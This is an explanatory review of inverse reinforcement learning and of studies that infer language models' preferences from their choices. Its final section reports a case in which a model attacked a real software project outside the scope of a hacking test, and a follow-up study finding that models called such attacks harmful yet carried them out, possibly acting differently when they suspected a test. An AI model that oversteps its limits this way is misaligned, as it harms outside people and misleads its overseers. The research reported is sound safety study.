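where λ is the weight of the bonus and v assigns a number to each state. The observer can choose any v, and each choice gives exactly one reward, under which v(s) is the value of state s. For Jonas, there are four unknown rewards (two places times two buses) and his behaviour supplies only two probabilities, so two numbers remain free.

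Economists have long studied this problem as dynamic discrete choice, and they often deal with the freedom by fixing some of the numbers in advance. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) describes one such normalisation from econometrics and another from machine learning. Economists commonly set the reward of one action to 0 in every state. If the observer does this for the blue bus, Jonas's behaviour determines the red-bus reward. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) uses the logarithm of the policy as a representative reward. For Jonas, this gives −0.31 for the red bus and −1.31 for the blue bus, which are the previous rewards with the same constant subtracted from both.

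Such conventions are harmless if the observer only wants to describe what Jonas does on the old routes. But an observer who used them to forecast his behaviour after the swap would predict that he takes the red bus, even if he rides it only to get to the beach. Cao and colleagues find a similar assumption in many popular methods, which tacitly treat the agent as myopic, caring only about the immediate reward.

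Recent work has extended these results without removing the ambiguity. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that in much more general environments, including continuous ones, behaviour still determines the reward only up to potential shaping and changes on events of probability zero. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) narrows the possibilities by assuming that the reward is sparse (mostly zero) or has another simple structure. Assuming sparsity wouldn't help with Jonas, because the beach reward and the red-bus reward each have two non-zero entries out of four.

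### Changing the environment

Watching Jonas after the swap would show which reward he has. If he takes the blue bus 73% of the time, he has the beach reward, and if he takes the red bus 73% of the time, he has the red-bus reward. If he takes each bus half the time, the beach and the bus contributed equally to his earlier choices. Cao and colleagues prove that observing someone act on the same reward in two sufficiently different environments determines that reward up to an added constant. This assumes that the reward depends only on the state and action. If Jonas's enjoyment of the red bus could also depend on whether it went to town or to the beach, the swap would introduce new unknowns.

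Observing the choices of people with different discount factors can also distinguish the two rewards. Suppose a more patient passenger has the same reward as Jonas and a discount factor of 0.9. Under the beach reward, the gap between the buses rises from 1 to 1.8 and the passenger takes the red bus 86% of the time. Under the red-bus reward, the figure stays at 73%. But it is hard to find two people who are known to want the same things and differ only in patience.

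A known end date can also separate the two rewards. On the last morning of his holiday, Jonas has no reason to prefer the red bus if he only wants to wake up at the beach, so he takes each bus half the time. If he likes the red bus itself, he still takes it 73% of the time. Cao and colleagues give general conditions for this to work. The reward must be the same every day, the observer must know what each final state is worth to the agent, and the agent's possible routes through the states must be varied enough.

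In practice, the observer has to estimate the agent's probabilities from a limited number of actions. Cao and colleagues warn that if two environments barely differ, small errors in these estimates can cause large errors in the inferred reward. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) confirms that one degree of freedom in the reward always remains, however many agents the observer watches.

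The observer may not need the exact reward to predict behaviour. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a review of the economic and machine-learning research, cites a proof that data from several environments can guarantee correct behaviour in a new one even if the reward is only partially identified. This holds when the transition matrices of the observed environments are linearly independent.

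### Designing the experiments

Amin and Singh let the observer choose the environments in which the agent acts. They assume that the reward depends only on the state and that the agent always acts optimally. The agent's behaviour can never reveal the reward's zero point or unit, or rule out a constant reward, but Amin and Singh regard these gaps as superficial. They show that a good choice of environments can reveal everything else about the reward.

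The method resembles finding Ana's utility for salad from gambles between soup and curry. The observer first offers the agent choices between staying in one state and moving to another, testing many pairs at once, until it finds the state the agent prefers to all the others. A similar search finds the worst state. For each remaining state, the observer then offers a choice between staying there for ever and taking a gamble that leads to the best or the worst state for ever. By adjusting the odds to halve the range of possible rewards each time, the observer can find the state's reward to any desired precision. With 100 states, seven environments are enough to find the best state, seven to find the worst, and seven more to find every other reward to within 1% of the range between the worst and best rewards.

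No real experimenter has this much control, so Amin and Singh also consider one who can only build walls in a maze. An agent that always walks to a square x may care only about x, or it may also get a smaller reward from a square y on the way. The experimenter can find out by building a wall that makes the route to x longer. Amin and Singh prove that always choosing the maze expected to rule out the most rewards in the worst case is nearly as good as the best possible strategy.

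This was tested on simulated mazes of 100 squares, where one square had a reward of 10, five had a reward of 1 and the rest had none. Even the best result from any single maze had an average error of more than 5 on the worst-estimated square, so the observer could hardly tell the large reward from the small ones.

Amin, Jiang and Singh (2017) study a machine that acts for a person in a series of tasks. Whenever it surprises the person by acting badly, the person demonstrates what it should have done. The aim is to limit the number of surprises, so the machine needs to learn only as much about the reward as its tasks require.

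### Other data and what they are good for

Skalse and colleagues work out what would remain undetermined about the reward with unlimited data from several sources. A trajectory is a complete sequence of states and actions from the start, and a fragment is any finite part of one.

| What the observer sees | What remains open, besides rewards for steps that can't occur |
|---|---|
| an optimal policy | any change that keeps the same actions optimal |
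| a Boltzmann-rational or causal-entropy policy | potential shaping and S′-redistribution |
| noisy comparisons of fragments | nothing |
| noisy comparisons of trajectories | potential shaping with equal potentials in all starting states |
| choices between lotteries over trajectories | the same, plus the unit of the reward |
| error-free comparisons of fragments | the unit, and in some environments much more |

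Noisy comparisons reveal more than perfect ones because the frequency of mistakes shows how much two fragments differ in reward. If a judge prefers the better fragment 73% of the time in one pair and 99% of the time in another, the difference must be larger in the second pair. Skalse and colleagues caution that this inference depends heavily on the exact form of the noise, so an observer who assumes the wrong form would misjudge the differences.

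Whether the remaining ambiguity matters depends on how the inferred reward will be used. Every source in the table except error-free comparisons is good enough for finding an optimal policy in the same environment. With error-free comparisons, a machine learns only an order, so it can't work out whether a risky action is worth taking. Observing a policy is generally not enough to find an optimal one in a new environment. Even noisy comparisons of fragments don't reveal how Jonas would value a red bus to town if all the fragments come from the old routes.

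### A wrong model of the agent

These results assume that the observer knows how the agent turns rewards into actions. Armstrong and Mindermann showed that the observer can't learn this from behaviour alone. Skalse and Abate ask how wrong the observer's model of this process can be before the inferred reward misleads.

The assumption that the agent always acts optimally tolerates no error. With the Boltzmann model, the observer still infers a reward with the right optimal policies as long as the agent takes every action sometimes and the best actions most often. For the full ranking of policies to be right as well, the observer can be wrong only about how noisy the agent is. The causal-entropy model also tolerates a wrong noise setting. None of the three models guarantees the right optimal policies if the observer has the wrong discount factor or transition probabilities.

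Skalse and Abate prove in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) that an error in the discount factor, however small, can make the inferred reward almost unrelated to the true one. In 2022, they had presumed that a small error would at least give a similar ranking of policies.

Suppose the observer thinks Jonas's discount factor is 0.49 when it is really 0.5. One reward that fits his behaviour under this assumption gives him 1 for each trip to the beach, −490 for each trip to town and 1,000 for each morning in town. With a discount factor of 0.49, the next morning's 1,000 is worth 490 a day earlier, which cancels the −490, so the red bus is better by 1. With the correct factor, the 1,000 is worth 500 a day earlier, so the blue bus is better by 9. A planner that combined this reward with the correct discount factor would send Jonas to town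 every day.

No sensible observer would choose such a reward. If the bonus were 10 and the charge 4.9, correcting the discount factor would only reduce the red bus's advantage from 1 to 0.9. Skalse and Abate suggest that restricting the admissible rewards might avoid their negative results, but the observer then has to be sure that the restriction doesn't exclude the true reward.

Skalse and Abate also prove that a slight error in the observed policy can reverse the inferred reward. Jonas might take the red bus 50.25% of the time if he barely prefers it, and 49.75% of the time if he barely prefers the blue one. An observer would need tens of thousands of rides to tell these apart. Because their measure of error ignores the size of the rewards, it treats mistaking one preference for the other as a complete reversal, even though Jonas would hardly mind the mistake.

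### What the discounted sum assumes

Adding up discounted rewards is a strong assumption about preferences. If two futures begin with the same step, that step contributes the same amount to both totals, so their ranking depends only on what follows. Koopmans proposed this property, stationarity, for streams like Eva's fruit subscriptions. It lets an observer predict what an agent will do in a state next year from what it does in that state today.

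The discount factor affects what the observer infers. In one of Amin and Singh's mazes, the agent goes to y, which is four steps away, rather than x, which is eleven steps away. If the agent stays wherever it arrives and has a discount factor of 0.8, the reward at y must be at least 21% of the reward at x. With a discount factor of 0.9, it must be at least 48%.

*Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024) notes that all earlier studies of what behaviour can reveal about rewards had assumed exponential discounting, with a constant discount factor γ. Hyperbolic discounters discount the near future more steeply than the distant future, so no single γ makes the gains and losses in potential shaping cancel at every delay. Results that rely on this cancellation may therefore not apply to them.

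A sum of rewards also can't represent getting tired of something unless the state records it. Suppose Jonas alternates between town and the beach because he gets bored of each after a day. If the reward depends only on where he wakes up, his trips to the beach imply that it is worth at least as much as town, and his trips back imply the reverse. The two rewards must therefore be equal, so the observer would conclude that he doesn't care where he is. Adding the previous day's location to the state lets the reward reflect his boredom. But a morning at the beach after a day in town is then a different state from a morning there after a day at the beach, and the observer has to see what he does in each.

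## Inferring the preferences of language models

A language model is a program that learns from huge amounts of text and then writes replies to a user's text, called the prompt. Researchers could infer a reward from what the model does, as with Jonas's bus rides, but they usually ask it to choose between options. They can ask thousands of questions, each in a new conversation, so earlier answers can't influence later ones.

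The observer usually also wants to predict choices outside the questionnaire, where a user may word the request differently, more may be at stake, or the model may have to act instead of answering. To do so, the observer has to assume that the model's ranking stays the same under each change. These three assumptions serve the same purpose as invariance axioms, and researchers have tested all of them.

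### Ways to collect choices

Researchers have used three kinds of choice data:

- budget tasks, in which the model divides money between goods at given prices
- forced choices, in which it must pick one of two described outcomes
- tasks, in which it does something, either for real or in a simulation

Chen and colleagues (2023), in *The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT*, had OpenAI's GPT make 25 budget decisions in each of four areas: risk, time, sharing with others, and food. They used Afriat's efficiency index and three similar measures to score how consistent its choices were, and compared the scores with those of people in earlier studies. The experiments are now mainly of historical interest because the models have changed so much. They also covered only a few kinds of goods, whereas later researchers wanted to know how models rank almost anything.

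### Fitting utilities to answers

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) used forced choices to infer the preferences of 23 language models. They showed each model pairs of outcomes drawn from a set of 500, such as "You receive a pet parrot", and asked, "Which implied state of the world would you prefer?" The model had to reply "A" or "B". Models choose their words partly at random, so the researchers usually gave each prompt ten times. They also swapped the order of the options.

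The 500 outcomes make 124,750 pairs. Mazeika and colleagues asked about only some of these and used the answers to fit a random utility model. In this model, each outcome's utility varies independently around its own mean μ with its own variance σ². The probability of choosing x over y is then

Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) ÷ √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) ),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. If the means are 1 apart and both variances are 0.5, the model chooses the better outcome 84% of the time. A computer searches for the means and variances that best match the answers.

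To check the fit, the researchers held back some pairs and predicted that the model would choose the outcome with the higher mean. These predictions were more accurate for larger models. Larger models' choices also formed fewer loops. Among three outcomes picked at random, the largest models' choices formed a loop less than 1% of the time, compared with 25% for coin flips. When asked open-ended questions, such as which painting from a museum they would save from a fire, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time.

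The held-out test supports the assumption that one ranking, with some noise, describes a model's answers. But both outcomes in a held-out pair have already appeared in other pairs, and the question has the same form. The test therefore can't show whether the ranking would stay the same if the wording, the stakes or the setting changed.

### One ranking or several

Even within a fixed questionnaire, one noisy ranking may not be enough to predict a model's choices. In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) asked seven models which of two jokes was funnier, which of two people a runaway car should hit, which of two cities had more inhabitants, and which of two isotopes had the longer half-life. If a model has one ranking and the same kind of noise affects every item, its choices should satisfy strong stochastic transitivity. For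 example, if it chooses x over y 60% of the time and y over z 70% of the time, it should choose x over z at least 70% of the time. The observed violations were too large for chance to explain, even with the wording and order fixed.

Chawla and colleagues say that this rules out every random utility model with a single underlying ranking, including the one that Mazeika and colleagues used. That claim is too strong, because Mazeika and colleagues' model allows the utilities of some outcomes to be noisier than others. Suppose x, y and z have mean utilities of 2, 1 and 0, with standard deviations of 10, 0.1 and 0.1. The model then predicts that y will be chosen over z almost always, but x over z only 58% of the time. But it can't produce a loop of majority choices, and Chawla and colleagues found such loops. In the car dilemmas, for example, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b chose to sacrifice a male athlete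 over a male executive, the executive over an old woman, and the old woman over the athlete.

They propose that a model switches between several consistent rankings, much as a canteen's customers can together produce a loop even though each is consistent. A mixture of rankings often predicted held-out answers better than a single ranking. For the car dilemmas, the effective number of rankings ranged from one for Google's Gemma 4 31B to almost five for DeepSeek-R1 14B.

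Chawla and colleagues suggest that models absorb conflicting values from the millions of authors whose text they learn from. But it also took almost five rankings to describe how one model, OLMo 3 7B, compared city populations, a task that hardly involves values. Some of the rankings may therefore be different ways of guessing.

### Option order and wording

Some models choose by position, like the reader in Rubinstein and Salant's example who picks whichever file is on top. Mazeika and colleagues found that when GPT-4o had no clear preference between two outcomes, it often answered "A" regardless of which was listed first, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet often answered "B". They interpret this as a way of expressing indifference in a forced choice. If a model answers "A" ten times in each order, it has chosen each outcome ten times, so averaging the two orders gives 50%. Utilities fitted to the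 averaged answers predicted held-out pairs much better, which they consider strong evidence for their interpretation.

Averaging would also help if the models simply had a bias towards one letter, and such a bias can hide a real preference. *AI Revealed Preferences* (Wang, Lobanova and colleagues, 2026) estimates the bias separately by adding a constant to the score of the option in one position. Suppose a model would choose x over y 62% of the time without any bias. A strong pull towards the first option could make it choose x 99.6% of the time when x comes first and 1.1% when x comes second. The average is 50.3%, which looks like indifference. With enough answers, estimating the bias could recover the 62%.

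The effect of option order varies between models. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) tests 30 models on choices between short-term and long-term rewards, and calls a model's order bias catastrophic if fewer than 10% of its choices stay the same when the options are swapped. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) adopts a related axiom that if two labels stand for the same option, the model must choose each with the same probability. Researchers can check this directly from the model's next-word probabilities.

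The evidence is mixed on how much a question's wording affects the preferences inferred from a model. Mazeika and colleagues translated their questions into six other languages, added typing errors, rephrased the question, changed the labels and placed it after long software logs. The fitted utilities of GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini hardly changed. In the study of short-term and long-term rewards, however, some models' choices shifted by more than 20 percentage points between framings, while others' barely changed. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026) also finds that a model's judgements depend on how researchers ask for them, and recommends checking them against people's answers where possible. It adds that people are inconsistent too, so the useful question is whether models are less consistent than people.

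These findings can all be true because Mazeika and colleagues measured the correlation between whole lists of utilities, and that correlation can stay high while many close choices flip. An observer could trust the broad order of the outcomes but not a prediction about two that are nearly tied.

Researchers who survey language models to see whether they share a culture's values often assume that a model that agrees with the culture on a few issues will agree with it on others. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) tested this and two other common assumptions in *Randomness, Not Representation*, and concluded that such surveys have significant limitations.

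### When a model can decline to choose

A forced choice imposes completeness, because the model has to rank the two options even if it has no preference between them. *Mind the Gap* (Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens when 24 models can also answer "equal preference" or "depends". The paper ranks 16 values, such as truthfulness and privacy, once from the models' answers to direct questions about which value matters more, and once from their choices in 3,000 described dilemmas.

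When models had to choose every time, the correlation between their rankings from direct questions and from dilemmas varied widely. When the direct questions alone also offered answers that let models avoid choosing, models gave those answers between 48% and 100% of the time. Mahajan and colleagues excluded them, and the remaining answers matched the choices in the dilemmas much better. For Llama 3.1 405B, the correlation rose from about 0.2 to about 0.7. When the dilemmas offered the extra answers too, the correlation fell to around zero or below for many models.

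The last result suggests that much of the order in forced answers comes from the format. It doesn't necessarily mean that the models' choices contradict their stated values, because many models rarely committed themselves in the dilemmas, and the second ranking was based only on the choices they did make.

"Depends" may also mean that the model has no ranking of the two outcomes, rather than that it ranks them equally. A slight improvement to one outcome should settle the choice in its favour if the two were exactly tied, but if the model had no ranking of them, it may still have none after the improvement.

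### Changing the stakes

Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, tested the effect of such improvements. They took outcomes from Mazeika and colleagues' list and wrote seven versions of each, with each version adding more of whatever made the outcome worth choosing. After several checks, they kept 100 of these sets. Each model then compared every version with 30 other outcomes, 20 times per pair. If the model's preferences are coherent, a better version should never win less often than a worse one against the same alternative.

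Across 16 model configurations, this held for an average of 59.5% of the comparisons between a ladder and an alternative. The next table shows the figure for six models with and without "reasoning", where the model works through the question before answering.

| Model | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |
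| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 71.9% | 74.0% |
| GLM-4.5 Hybrid | 79.5% | 70.7% |

The models usually recognised which version of an outcome was better, choosing it 97% of the time on average when they compared two versions directly. The test is also strict, since one small dip anywhere on the ladder counts as a failure. A curve without reversals usually came close to the observed results. Even so, if a model chose x over y, an observer can't safely assume that it will choose an improved x over y.

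A good held-out score would not have revealed this problem. Ajayi and colleagues fitted a simple formula to 80% of the pairs and used it to predict the rest. When the model chose the ladder's outcome in one answer but not in another, the formula gave that choice a higher probability in the first case about 92% of the time.

The results also complicate the claim that larger models are more coherent. GPT-5.4 did worse than its smaller Mini version, whereas Mazeika et al. and Wang et al. both found fewer loops in more capable models. The findings may differ because three outcomes picked at random from a long list rarely include two versions of the same thing, so counting loops among them misses most reversals of this kind.

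Mazeika and colleagues draw their most striking conclusions from changes in quantity. They model the utility of N units of a good as a ln N + b, and infer from the fitted curves that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten lives in the United States for one in Japan. If a is the same for both countries, multiplying both numbers of lives by the same factor leaves their ranking unchanged, as under homotheticity, so one exchange rate applies at every scale. If a differs, the rate depends on how many lives are at stake. Predictions for numbers the questionnaire didn't include therefore depend on the formula as well as the answers. Ajayi and colleagues left out outcomes that vary only in quantity, so their results don't test these rates.

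### From answers to actions

Choosing between descriptions has no consequences for the model. Wang and colleagues made 20 models carry out the task they chose, or at least begin it. In one experiment, models chose between a shorter and a longer version of the same task. They chose the shorter one more often for tedious tasks, such as sorting words alphabetically, than for creative ones, such as inventing metaphors. In another, models chose which of two questions to answer, and strongly avoided questions where an honest answer would be unwelcome.

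Wang and colleagues argue that these choices are revealed preferences because the model has to do the work. This assumes that the model takes the coming work into account when it writes its choice on the first line. They also cite Zhou and Ackerman, who tried to get better work from models by using the models' preferences as an incentive and found no reliable effect.

Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, compared language models' stated priorities with their decisions. In each medical case, GPT-5 at two reasoning settings, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 4 Scout could diagnose an illness, rule it out or defer the decision. These decisions depend on both beliefs and values, so the researchers separately asked the models how likely the illness was. They then found the penalties for false alarms, missed illnesses and deferrals that best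 explained the decisions.

Suppose a false alarm has a loss of 1, a missed illness 4 and a deferral 0.5, and the illness has probability p. The expected loss is 1 − p for diagnosing the illness and 4p for ruling it out. A model that minimises expected loss rules the illness out if p is below 12.5%, diagnoses it if p is above 50%, and defers in between.

The fitted costs accounted for 61% to 82% of decisions, depending on the model. The costs the models reported accounted for only 24% to 60%. The fitted costs have an advantage because they were fitted to these decisions, but the gap is still large for some models.

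A harder test is to predict how decisions will change. The researchers used a model's fitted costs to predict how much its decisions would improve when they told it which costs to use. The predicted and actual improvements were moderately correlated (0.56). When they instead told it the true probability of illness, the correlation was slightly negative (−0.26). Stating a probability changed the costs implied by the model's decisions, when it should have changed only the model's beliefs. This happened even when the stated probability was the model's own estimate.

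### An attack that the model called harmful

In July 2026, during a test of hacking skills, Anthropic's model Mythos 5 tried to attack a real software project unrelated to the test. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI, 2026) describes the case in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* and says that no real-world harm resulted. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports unsanctioned actions that affected real people or organisations in nine of the 43 original runs, so the model's conduct varied even within the same evaluation.

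The technical report *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) compares the model's answers with its actions from the same starting point. The researchers returned to a moment just before the attack and added facts to the model's notes that suggested or stated that the project's maintainer was a real person outside the test. They then either asked the model about the situation or let it continue in a simulation.

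With about four added facts, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. When it continued the task instead, it attacked in every run, even with 16 added facts. Adding an explicit instruction not to attack stopped it in 22 of 25 runs. An observer who relied on the model's answers would have expected about four facts to usually be enough to stop it.

Six of the seven models in this comparison often attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that attacking would harm real people. The result depends partly on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found a clear gap between what the models said and what they did in three models.

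A model's statement that an attack would cause harm is a judgement about consequences, and doesn't show whether the model prefers attacking to stopping. The model could expect harm both when asked and while working, and still prefer to finish the task. Or it could state one belief when asked and form a different one while working. Järviniemi and colleagues lean towards the second explanation for Mythos 5, which often wrote while working that the maintainer was simulated and gave reasons that didn't support this. They call this a form of "motivated reasoning", but caution that their evidence about its cause is indirect.

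The models may also behave differently because they suspect a test. In a further set of 100 simulated scenarios, Mythos 5 tried to complete an attack on an outside target in 60% of runs, and its successor, Mythos 5.1, in 0.3%. Newer Anthropic models were also much more likely to recognise that the researchers were testing their alignment. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore can't tell how much of the fall would remain if the models didn't suspect a test.
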